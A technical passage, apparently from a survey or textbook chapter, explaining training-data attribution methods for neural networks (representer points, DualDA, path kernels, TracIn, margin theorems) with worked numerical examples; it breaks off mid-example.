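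The equal shares can't affect the ranking, but they make up nearly the whole prediction, because w* is close to w and the remaining terms add up only to the small difference between the two models' outputs. The term with H⁻¹ determines the ranking, and it is nearly the influence of each example on the prediction when only the last layer can change. Sui and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to influence functions. They write their score as a weight times the ordinary inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), but deriving that form requires dividing by the vector φ(xᵢ), and dividing by a vector is not generally defined. It is cleaner to treat φ(xᵢ)·H⁻¹φ(x) as a different kernel.

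In their tests, the new kernel fixed both faults. The four queries got different lists, and the lists stayed the same across a twentyfold range of uphill step sizes. The kernel was only slightly better than representer points at finding wrong labels, by at most 3%, on training sets with 20–30% of the labels deliberately flipped.

### Axioms for weight times kernel

So far the product of a weight and a similarity has come from the linear last layer. Tsai and colleagues argue for it from general principles. They consider any method that assigns a score to each pair of a training example and a query, and they propose six axioms:

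- Efficiency: the scores of all training examples add up to the model's output on the query.
- Self-explanation: an example with score zero on itself has score zero on every query.
- Symmetric zero: if two examples have nonzero scores on themselves, and one has score zero on the other, the reverse score is also zero.
- Symmetric cycle: if we go around a ring of training examples and multiply each one's score on the next, we get the same product in both directions.
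- Continuity: a tiny change in the query changes the scores only slightly.
- Irreducibility: for any group of training examples, the table of their scores on one another has a determinant of at least zero.

Their theorem states that a method satisfies the last five if and only if every score has the form cᵢK(xᵢ, x), for some weights cᵢ and some continuous kernel K. Efficiency is separate, and can hold exactly only if the model's function is a weighted sum of the kernel at the training points. Otherwise, they look for the closest weighted sum.

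The cycle axiom does most of the work. Write s(i, j) for the score of example i on example j, and assume that no score is zero. Choose one example, number 1, and define the weight of every other example as cᵢ = s(i, 1)/s(1, i). Dividing s(i, j) by cᵢ should now give a symmetric similarity, the same for i and j as for j and i. If we write out that equation and clear the fractions, we get

s(1, i)·s(i, j)·s(j, 1) = s(1, j)·s(j, i)·s(i, 1),

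which is the cycle axiom for three examples. Irreducibility then makes the symmetric similarity an inner product of features.

The irreducibility axiom is too strong as stated. For a group of one, the determinant is the example's score on itself, so the axiom rules out negative weights. But a support vector machine gives negative weights to the whole negative class. In the four-point machine, the example at −1 contributes −0.5 to its own score, so the formula that the axioms are meant to justify violates irreducibility. A natural fix is to require that any nonzero determinant have the same sign as the product of the examples' scores on themselves. Scores of the form weight times kernel always satisfy this requirement.

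Symmetric zero is easier to reject on principle, because the effects of removing training examples don't satisfy it. For example, suppose a hard-margin support vector machine without a constant b is trained on positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a negative example at (−0.4, −0.7). The solution is w = (1, 1), and the negative example is not a support vector.

| Training set | w | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) |
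|---|---|---|---|
| All three examples | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Without (1, 0) | (0.62, 1.08) | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Without (0, 1) | (1, 0.86) | 1 | 0.86 |

Removing (1, 0) changes the score at (0, 1), but removing (0, 1) does not change the score at (1, 0). Both examples affect their own scores, so the axiom applies, but it does not hold. Even for a support vector machine, the axiom is therefore incompatible with the view that attribution should measure how retraining without an example changes the score.

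The self-explanation axiom is also open to doubt if we measure effects on the loss. In the earlier example, where gradient descent trained on A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1) together, removing B left B's own hinge loss at zero but raised the loss of a positive query at (0, 1) from 2/3 to 1.

Even if we accept all the axioms, the theorem establishes less than it seems to. Apart from continuity and the case of zero scores, the axioms only compare training examples with one another. Suppose the matrix G of kernel values between training examples is invertible, and let gᵢ(x) be any continuous functions that agree with G at the training points. Then K(x, z) = g(x)·G⁻¹g(z) is a valid kernel with K(xᵢ, x) = gᵢ(x), so the scores on new queries can be almost anything and still have the required form. The axioms also don't single out one method. Tsai and colleagues show that representer points and influence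 functions both fit the form, with different kernels.

### DualDA: a support vector machine on top of the network

If the goal is zeros in the weighted sum, the obvious step is to change the loss of the refitted layer. DualDA, the method of Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, replaces the last layer with a multiclass support vector machine. It solves

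minimize ½ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to the condition that, for every training example, the score of the labelled class exceeds the score of each other class by at least 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each example i now has one multiplier aᵢⱼ for every wrong class j, and these multipliers add up to at most C. The weights in the prediction formula are

cᵢⱼ = −aᵢⱼ for a wrong class j, and cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ for the labelled class,

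where k runs over the wrong classes. The score of example i for class j is again cᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x). As with cross-entropy, an example raises its own class and lowers its rivals by equal total weights. But if it beats every rival by more than 1, complementary slackness makes all its multipliers zero and it drops out. An image of a wolf that the features barely distinguish from a fox will have a positive weight for "wolf" and a negative one for "fox", and zero for "zebra".

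All four properties hold for the refitted layer. We can delete every training image whose weights are all zero, fit the support vector machine again on the same features, and get the same classifier. Yolcu and colleagues use C to control the number of support vectors. With C = 0.1 on a set of animal photographs, about 0.1% of the training images accounted for a query's entire score.

They also tried a simpler way to get sparsity, which was to keep only the largest representer-point weights and set the rest to zero. With as many nonzero weights as DualDA, the truncated sum approximated the original network poorly on two of their three datasets and deteriorated less on the third. Tens of thousands of small weights add up, so cutting them off is a bad substitute for using a loss that produces zero weights.

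DualDA fits its support vector machine to the labels rather than the network's outputs, so the two models may not agree. Yolcu and colleagues compared them and found that their last-layer weights, scores and predicted classes were very similar, about as similar as for representer points. In tests against other attribution methods, DualDA ranked near the top and took a small fraction of the computing time.

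A DualDA score can differ from the example's influence, though. The theorem that equates the two for examples off the margin fails for the two-example machine in the previous section, because its proof does not account for kinks in the other examples' losses.

We can work out what the influence is in the two-class case without a constant b. Suppose example i falls short of the margin, so its multiplier is at the ceiling C, and suppose the multipliers of all margin examples lie strictly between 0 and C. If we reduce the weight of example i in the loss slightly, its share of w shrinks. The margin examples adjust their multipliers and stay on the margin, so their scores don't change. The change in w must therefore be perpendicular to the features of every margin example. This gives

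influence of i on f(x) = C yᵢ φ(xᵢ)·Pφ(x),

where P removes from a vector everything that lies in the span of the margin examples' features. The DualDA score is the same expression without P.

For instance, a two-dimensional version of the two-example machine could have its positive example at (1, 0), its negative example at (−0.5, −0.5) and C = 0.8. The solution is then w = (1, 0.4), which puts the positive example on the margin and the negative one inside it. At the query (1, 1), the negative example contributes 0.8 to the score, but its influence is only 0.4, because the positive example cancels the half of that contribution that lies along the direction (1, 0).

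The mismatch between DualDA scores and influence is worst where DualDA is sparsest. If the features separate the classes and C is large, the solution is the hard-margin one and every support vector is on the margin, so the theorem covers only the examples whose score is zero. As long as the multipliers stay below the ceiling, slightly reweighting a support vector does not change the solution, so its influence is zero while its DualDA score is not. The scores should therefore be read as exact contributions to a weighted sum.

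### The support vector effect

Amin and Khanna argue in *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs* (2023) that ordinary networks end up with something close to a support vector machine, even without building one deliberately as DualDA does. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its last-layer features are linearly separable, and further training pushes the last layer toward the boundary with the widest margin. Under their "sparse representer theorem", if gradient descent has trained a network to zero error, its prediction on any query is a weighted sum of last-layer similarities to fewer than d training examples, where d is the number of features.

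If we read the theorem as describing the limit of training, it is consistent with cross-entropy making all weights nonzero. After any finite amount of training, every example still has some weight, but the weights of correctly classified examples far from the boundary shrink much faster than those of examples near it, so a few examples come to dominate the sum.

Amin and Khanna see this as a defect for attribution. The few dominant examples are the same for every query, so last-layer scores reflect the class and not the particular input. In the extreme case, they could attribute every correct prediction of a class to a single mislabelled training image. This probably also explains the identical lists that Sui and colleagues found, and the four images behind all 12 antelope errors. Amin and Khanna report the same pattern in networks that don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The estimated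 influence of almost every training example was near zero when they used only last-layer features, but reasonably spread out when they used the raw inputs and all layers.

The approximation may not be at fault. A real support vector machine also uses the same support vectors for every query, and only the similarities vary. If its kernel hardly distinguishes between members of a class, the ranking will be nearly the same for the whole class, and this is correct because the boundary does depend on those few examples. The ranking seems unhelpful because someone who asks why a particular photograph was classified as a deer usually wants to see training photographs that resemble it, and a list of the examples that determine the boundary won't provide them.

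Amin and Khanna address this by dropping the weights and keeping the similarity. Their method, Prediction-As-Embedding, represents each input by the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and returns the training examples whose probabilities are closest to the query's. If the network assigns a photograph 60% for deer and 35% for antelope, the method looks for training images with similar probabilities. It needs no gradients or refitting, and it works with any model that outputs probabilities.

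Research on text classification supports the idea that plain similarity might be enough. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that retrieving the most similar training texts gave different examples than gradient-based methods did, but that the two sets of examples had comparable desirable characteristics. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that similarity methods scale far better than gradient methods, but argue that the representations are heuristic choices that nobody optimized for attribution, and that this limits how faithful the results can be.

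A similarity score also doesn't depend on whether the network trained on the image being compared, so an unseen near-copy of the query would score highest. In the four-point machine, the training example at 3 is the nearest one to a query at 2.5, yet deleting it changes nothing. When the network is almost certain, thousands of training images all have probabilities close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. Similarity scores can show which training examples the network treats like the query, but they have none of the four properties of support vectors.

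### Features that the data also shaped

Every method in this section holds the features fixed, but the network learned those features from the same training examples. An example with zero weight in the last layer can therefore still be the reason a feature exists.

A network with three parameters is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂),

so that u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ is the single feature and v is the last layer. Start with u₁ = u₂ = 0 and v = 1, and train with very small gradient steps on the hinge loss of two positive examples, P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 2). Both examples move the parameters until the loss on Q reaches zero, after which P continues alone. Training ends at about u₁ = 0.75, u₂ = 0.45 and v = 1.33.

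The feature is now 0.75 for P and 0.89 for Q. If we refit v as a hard-margin support vector machine without a constant, we get 1.33 again, with P as the only support vector. Q has weight zero, so refitting v without it changes nothing. But if we retrain the whole network without Q, u₂ stays at zero, because P has no second coordinate. The score at the query (0, 1) then falls from 0.59 to 0, so this prediction depends entirely on Q even though Q has weight zero in the last-layer sum.

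Amin and Khanna call the focus on the last layer "a popular yet bad idea" for finding influential examples. Tsai and colleagues compared last-layer similarity with the gradient kernel, which takes all layers into account, using the same weights, summed over the training run, for both. For each query, they removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that a method scored as most harmful to the prediction, then retrained the network and recorded how much the query's score rose. On two classes of CIFAR-10, the average rise was 2.26 with last-layer similarity and 3.26 with the gradient kernel. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, it was 1.34 against 2.08. On handwritten digits, there was no clear difference (3.44 against 3.52). Last-layer similarity therefore finds many of the examples that matter, but in two of these three cases it misses a good part of what the other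 layers learned.

Yeh and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to hidden layers, because we can treat any hidden unit as the output of a smaller network and decompose it the same way. This tells us more about where a feature came from, but each decomposition still holds the layers below the unit fixed.

The objection does not apply when the features are fixed. People often take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, freeze it, and train only a new last layer on their own examples. For those examples, a last-layer decomposition leaves nothing out. If the new layer is trained with a hinge loss and a penalty on the weights, the deletion guarantees of the support vector machine also hold for the whole model. The weighted sum has no terms for the data used to learn the features, which are a separate training set.

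## Weighted sums over the whole training run

A last-layer sum leaves out how the training data shaped the features. We can include this by recording how much each training example changed the model's output on the query as the parameters moved from their random initial values to their final ones.

### From one step to the whole run

Let eᵢ be minus the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output on that example. We call it the example's error signal. If the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is yᵢ − f(xᵢ), the amount by which the output is too low. A gradient step of size η moves the parameters by η Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ). Taking the inner product with the gradient at a query x gives the approximate change in output that we met earlier,

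η Σᵢ eᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where K is the gradient kernel at the current parameters. Adding up all the steps t gives

f(x) after training ≈ f(x) before training + Σᵢ Σₜ η eᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x).

The inner sum over t is the contribution of example i. The formula is exact for a linear model because the gradient of the output doesn't depend on the parameters.

Suppose a model f(x) = wx is trained with half the squared error as the loss on two examples with label 1, one at x = 1 and one at x = 2. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each example adds 0.1·eᵢxᵢ to w at each step, where eᵢ is its error signal. In the first step both error signals are 1, so the examples add 0.1 and 0.2. At w = 0.3 the error signals are 0.7 and 0.4, so the examples add 0.07 and 0.08. After two steps w is 0.45, with 0.17 from the example at x = 1 and 0.28 from the example at x = 2.

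If training continues, w approaches 0.6, where the total loss is lowest. The two examples conflict, so their error signals approach 0.4 and −0.2 rather than zero. Each further step then adds 0.04 to the first example's contribution and subtracts 0.04 from the second's. After 10 steps the contributions are 0.52 and 0.08, and after 100 steps they are 4.12 and −3.52, although w is about 0.6 both times.

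These sums therefore describe the training run, not just the final model. Two runs that reach the same w can rank the examples in opposite orders because one ran longer. An example's contribution may be large only because updates from another example kept canceling it. If a model can fit all its examples exactly, the error signals shrink to zero and the contributions can settle, but noisy or contradictory labels prevent this.

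A penalty on the parameters also makes the contributions converge if we shrink them along with the parameters. With a penalty of 0.05w², each step first multiplies w by 0.99. If each step also multiplies all past contributions by 0.99, they approach 4.12 and −3.53. These limits are the representer-point contributions from the previous section, each an error signal times an input, divided by the strength of the penalty. They no longer depend on when training stops, but they are still large and mostly cancel.

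### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made the steps infinitely small, which turns the sum over steps into an integral over training time. He defined the path kernel as the gradient kernel accumulated over training,

P(xᵢ, x) = ∫ Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt,

and then multiplied and divided each contribution by it:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(xᵢ, x), with aᵢ(x) = ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt / P(xᵢ, x).

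Here f₀ is the untrained network. The weight aᵢ is the example's average error signal, where the average counts times more heavily when the gradient kernel between the example and the query was large. The result looks like the prediction formula of a support vector machine, and Domingos concluded that any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine.

However, the weights depend on the query. Suppose an example's error signal is 1 at the first of two steps and 0.2 at the second, and its kernel value is 1 and then 3 with one query, but 3 and then 1 with another. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, but the example's weight is (1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4 for the first query and (3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8 for the second. Domingos mentions this dependence in a remark, and both *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) and *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural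 networks* (2025) point out that it distinguishes his formula from an ordinary kernel machine, whose weights depend only on the training data.

This matters because almost any function has this form when the weights can depend on the query. For any function g and any kernel K that is never zero, the weights aᵢ(x) = g(x)/(nK(xᵢ, x)) over n examples make the sum equal g(x) exactly.

*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) removes the dependence by assuming that each example's error signal keeps the same sign throughout training. The weight is then just that sign, and the size of the error signal becomes part of the kernel. But in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object that the new similarity isn't symmetric, and therefore isn't a kernel, because it includes the training example's error signal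 but not the query's.

This dispute matters less for attribution, because an example's contribution, ∫ eᵢKₜ dt, is well defined before we divide it by anything. It matters more for Domingos's further conclusion that his result casts doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations of the data. We choose a support vector machine's kernel before training, but we know the path kernel only afterwards, because the training examples determine the path.

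### Exact sums for steps of finite size

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the first-order formula is slightly wrong at each one. Bell and colleagues make it exact by averaging the query's gradient along the straight line between the parameters before and after the step. They keep the training examples' gradients at their values from the start of the step, since the algorithm used those values. The inner product of the average query gradient and the parameter change is exactly the change in output.

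In practice, a set of equally spaced points approximates the average. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, using one point per step (the first-order formula) gave predictions that clearly differed from the network's, but using 200 points gave a close match.

This gives a separate set of weights for each training step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues combine them into a single set by treating the final log-softmax as part of the network. The output for each class is then the logarithm of its probability, and the loss is the negative of the output for the labelled class. The error signal is always 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so every training example has the same weight at every step.

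The information about errors is still present, but it is now in the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label is proportional to one minus that probability. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, compared with 0.5 at 50%. The kernel therefore combines similarity with how wrong the network still was. It also assigns an image different features depending on whether it is a training example or a query.

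Most networks train with random batches and more elaborate update rules. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives similar sums for stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. The sums hold for the average output over random batches, up to an error proportional to the step size. With momentum, an example's gradient keeps moving the parameters after its batch has passed. Adam and RMSprop rescale each parameter separately, which changes the inner product in the kernel. The theorems assume smooth networks, which excludes the common nonlinearity max(0, z).

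### The dual form of a linear layer

For a single linear layer there is an exact sum that needs no averaging. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. Each use of a training example adds to W the product of two vectors: the layer's input hₜ at that moment, and a vector dₜ, which is minus the step size times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After training, the layer's output on a query is

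Wh = W₀h + Σₜ dₜ(hₜ·h),

where W₀ is the initial matrix and t runs over every use of every training example.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, note that researchers had known this identity since the 1960s but had not used it to study deep networks. One reason is that it requires a lot of storage. Their digit classifier trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 images, so they had to save 384,000 inputs for each of its three layers.

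For each test image, they added up the similarities hₜ·h by class. In the last layer, the class with the largest total was usually the one the network predicted, even when the prediction was wrong. For correctly classified images, the two matched 85% of the time, compared with 75% in the first layer. For misclassified images, the last layer's largest total matched the network's prediction 60% of the time and the true class only 21% of the time.

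They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. The training on clothing lowered its accuracy on digits from 97% to 45%, and the network then classified one clear image of a 1 as a 3. In the last layer, the largest total for this image came from dresses, which were also labeled 3. The sum still contains all the terms from the digits, but the terms from the clothing outweigh them.

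Each term also depends on dₜ, which determines its sign and much of its size. A training image very similar to the query can contribute almost nothing if the network already classified it correctly. Irie and colleagues tried including the length of dₜ but found no consistent pattern, probably because the length does not include the signs.

The dual form, applied to the last layer, splits the whole network's output exactly among the training examples. The sum over the run also does this if the steps are tiny, but it gives the examples different shares. The three-parameter network from the previous section, f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), shows how much the shares can differ. After training on P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 2), its score at the query (0, 1) is 0.59.

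| | Initial parameters | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual form of the last layer | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sum over the run, all layers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Fall in score after retraining without the example | – | 0.09 | 0.59 |

The dual form treats the query's final feature as fixed. It multiplies this feature by the initial value of v and attributes the product to the initial parameters, even though the feature exists only because of Q. The sum over all layers attributes the feature to Q and is much closer to the removal effects.

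More than one exact sum is possible even when all the layers are included. Bell and colleagues point out that we could get another by connecting two successive parameter settings with a path other than a straight line.

### Why nearly every example contributes

In these sums, an example's contribution is zero only if its terms are zero at every step or cancel out. At the start of training, the network is wrong about almost everything, so almost every example has an error signal, even with the hinge loss.

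The four-point support vector machine from earlier has negative examples at −4 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 3. Gradient descent with tiny steps on the hinge loss, starting from w = 0 and with no constant b, reaches the same solution, w = 1. But all four examples move w at first, because they all score 0. The example at −4 stops contributing when w reaches 0.25 and the one at 3 when w reaches 0.33. After that, only the examples at −1 and 1 move w.

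| Example | −4 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to w in the support vector machine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution to w over the training run | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Retraining without one or both of the outer examples still ends at w = 1. So an example can contribute to the run even though removing it has no effect. The inner examples do contribute more, because they stay active longer. Bell and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in a small network, where some examples near the decision boundary counted slightly more than others in their class. They attribute this to the late steps, when only the few examples that the network still gets wrong contribute.

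### TracIn

Replaying every step of a large training run is impractical. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which needs only a few checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). TracIn tracks the loss on the query instead of the model's output, so the query must have a label.

If each training step used a single example, we could credit that example with the whole fall in the query's loss during the step, and the credits would add up exactly to the total fall over training. Real steps use batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual change among the examples in a batch. Garima and colleagues therefore use the first-order formula, which is already a sum over examples. For 100 test digits, the change it predicted at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

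The practical version replaces the steps by checkpoints θₖ with step sizes ηₖ:

score of example z on query q = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z; θₖ)·∇L(q; θₖ).

Training on z lowers the query's loss if the score is positive and raises it if the score is negative. For instance, a text classifier correctly labelled an article about the Spanish president Manuel Azaña as "office holder". Among correctly classified training articles, the three with the most negative scores were about artists. Two of these artists were also politicians, and the third had a father who was a politician.

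The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, and it uses the parameters at the next checkpoint instead of those at the visit, so the scores depend on which checkpoints are chosen. For handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the full first-order scores than those from the last checkpoint, since gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. The formula also gives scores to examples that were never in the training set. Such a score measures what the example would have contributed if training had used it at each checkpoint.

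To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by each image's score on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but this result is little evidence of how well TracIn attributes predictions to training examples. An example's score on itself is Σₖ ηₖ‖∇L(z; θₖ)‖², so the ranking depends only on the size of each example's own gradients.

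Cancellation, as in the +0.04 and −0.04 above, is a practical concern for TracIn. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that it inflates scores computed from a network's later layers, and recommends computing them from the word-embedding layer, a language model's first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this and proves that including parameters with a lot of cancellation can improve the scores. Cancelling terms can therefore be informative. In the two-example model, they correctly show that the examples pull w in opposite directions, though the size of the terms depends on how long training lasts.

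### Why the sums do not predict removal

Removing an example from the two-example model changes w much less than its contribution suggests.

| Steps | w | Contribution, example at 1 | Fall in w without it | Contribution, example at 2 | Fall in w without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.12 | 0.10 | −3.52 | −0.40 |

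The first row shows why. Without the example at 1, w is 0.2 after the first step instead of 0.3. The example at 2 then has a larger error signal, 0.6 instead of 0.4, so it adds 0.12 in the second step instead of 0.08. This makes up for 0.04 of the missing 0.17.

Changing one training step changes the parameters at which all later steps compute their gradients, but TracIn's sum has no term for this. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) identifies this omission as a hidden assumption of TracIn. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation that multiplies the effect of an early step by a factor I − ηH for each later step, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the later step's loss.

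In the two-example model this factor is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If we leave the example at 1 out of the first step only, w is 0.1 lower after that step, and the difference halves with each later step. The contribution still counts the full 0.1. By the same reasoning, an early document about quantum computing has less effect on the final language model if many similar documents follow.

Schioppa and colleagues also tested how long influence scores remain accurate. Starting from a checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training with the same batches, and compared the changes in test loss with the scores. For BERT, a language model, the correlation was high for the first few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For an image classifier, the correlation started lower and also declined. They conclude that such scores can predict the effect of briefly continuing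 training, but not of retraining.

Garima and colleagues don't accept removal as the standard. If a training set contains many near-copies of an image, deleting one barely changes the prediction, even though together they may determine it. A contribution sum gives each copy a share of the influence. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes the methods by how they define influence. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows changes over training time, while the other methods in the survey define influence by changes to the training set.

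TracIn's rankings can still help choose what to remove. The deletion test of Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training set. On handwritten digits, removing the examples that TracIn scored as most harmful raised the query's score by 4.20 on average, compared with 2.56 for influence functions. Random removal lowered the score by 0.50. On the other three datasets, TracIn's average rise was smaller than that of the gradient-kernel method from the previous section, by 0.42 on CIFAR-10, 0.49 on toxic comments and 0.38 on news articles. That method uses only the final network's kernel and so gives each example one weight for all queries.

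## Training examples on the margin of a neural network

Almost every example contributes to a sum over the whole training run. But for a classifier with the logistic loss, the early steps matter less the longer training lasts. Once the network fits the data, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss further, so the parameters grow without limit and most of their length comes from late steps. By then, only the training examples with the smallest scores have non-negligible error signals, so in the limit the sum includes just these margin examples.

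### The theorem and its assumptions

As before, write m = y·f(x) for an example's score times its label, so that a margin example is one with the smallest m. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, make four main assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous: for some number L, multiplying all parameters by any c > 0 multiplies every output by c^L.
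- The loss is the logistic loss or another one with an exponential tail.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- At some time the total loss falls below a threshold (ln 2 for the logistic loss), which is only possible if the network classifies every training example correctly.

A network of L layers with the nonlinearity max(0, z) and no added constants is homogeneous of order L. Constants added after the first layer usually break this homogeneity. If we double a, b and c in f(x) = abx + c, for example, abx quadruples but c only doubles. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, break it too.

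Under these assumptions, the loss goes to zero and the length of the parameters goes to infinity, so the parameters themselves don't converge. Lyu and Li prove that any direction they keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin problem with the linear score replaced by the network's output. Lyu and Li also describe a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks made of ordinary layers, by showing that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The parameters therefore converge in direction. If we rescale them so that the smallest m is 1, the limit satisfies

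θ = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with aᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ = 0 unless yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) = 1.

The parameters are a weighted sum of output gradients at the margin examples, and all other training examples have multiplier zero.

Homogeneity explains why the zeros occur. For example, suppose the network f(x) = abx, which has L = 2, is trained on x = 1 and x = 2, both with label +1. If a and b start equal and positive, they stay equal. Each example moves them in proportion to its input times the downward slope of its loss.

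| a = b | m for x = 1 and x = 2 | Slopes | Share of x = 2 in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.27 and 0.12 | 47% |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 0.018 and 0.00034 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 9 and 18 | 0.00012 and 0.000000015 | 0.025% |

The ratio of the two scores is always 2, but the slopes depend on the difference between the scores, which grows with the parameters. Although the logistic loss is never flat, it produces the same zeros as the hinge loss if we train forever.

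### From parameters to predictions

A weighted sum for the parameters isn't yet a weighted sum for a prediction. For a homogeneous network, a fact called Euler's identity connects the two. Start from

f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ)

and take the derivative of both sides with respect to c at c = 1. This gives

θ·∇f(x; θ) = L f(x; θ).

Now replace θ on the left by its weighted sum:

f(x) = (1/L) Σᵢ aᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x),

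where K is the gradient kernel at the rescaled parameters. Apart from the factor 1/L, this is the prediction formula of a support vector machine without a constant b. The multipliers are the same for every query, unlike the weights in Domingos's path-kernel formula.

We can check the formula on f(x) = abx. The margin problem is to minimize ½(a² + b²) subject to ab ≥ 1 and 2ab ≥ 1, and its solution is a = b = 1 (or both −1, which gives the same function). The example at 2 has m = 2, so its multiplier is zero. The gradient at x is (bx, ax), so the condition on the parameters is (1, 1) = a₁·(1, 1), and the multiplier a₁ of the example at 1 is 1. The gradient kernel is K(x, z) = (a² + b²)xz = 2xz, so the formula gives ½ · 1 · 2x = x, which equals f(x) at the solution.

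Lyu and Li draw the stronger conclusion that if we fix the limiting network's gradient kernel and train a hard-margin support vector machine with it, the machine's solution points in the same direction as the network's parameters. The deletion guarantees hold for this machine. Fixing the kernel resembles freezing the last-layer features, except that the gradient kernel covers the parameters of every layer. But the whole training set, including the examples with multiplier zero, helped to determine that kernel.

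The theorem doesn't limit how many training examples lie on the margin. The gradient kernel has one feature per parameter, so it usually has far more features than there are training examples. We saw that a support vector machine with enough independent features puts every example on the margin. But gradient features are far from independent, so we can't use this result to determine how many examples lie on a network's margin.

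With more than two classes, each pair of an example and a wrong class has its own multiplier. Most of these multipliers are zero, because an example usually has a single closest wrong class (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*).

### How close real training gets

The zeros appear only in the limit, and convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose the loss on each margin example is 10⁻⁶, so that m is about 14. An example whose m is 1% larger still has a slope 0.87 times as large. For its slope to be a hundred times smaller than a margin example's, the margin examples' m would have to reach about 460, which means a loss of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

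Training with a constant step size is too slow to produce a sharp margin. Lyu and Li show that the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, apart from logarithmic factors. On handwritten digits, they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, which brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and made the margin, relative to the length of the parameter vector, grow much faster than it did with constant steps. For an ordinary network, a band of examples with low scores is a more realistic picture than a sharp margin.

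The theorem is still informative about ordinary networks. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) used the weighted-sum condition to recover recognizable training images from the parameters of small classifiers. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, which is evidence that the weights encode those examples.

Some of the assumptions also seem stronger than necessary. The theorem doesn't cover a DenseNet, which has skip connections and constants, but Ji and Telgarsky tracked the normalized scores of the training images in one and found that they still settled. Lyu and Li saw the margin keep growing in a network with constants.

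### Deleting an example off the margin

If we delete an example whose multiplier is zero, the old parameters are still a KKT point of the smaller problem, as with a support vector machine. But the network's margin problem is generally not convex, so it can have several KKT points, and retraining may lead to a different one.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁·x) + v₂ max(0, u₂·x),

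and train it on three positive examples, P = (2, −1), Q = (−1, 2) and B = (10, 10). Start with v₁ = v₂ = 0.01, u₁ = (0.01, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.01), and use gradient flow on the logistic loss.

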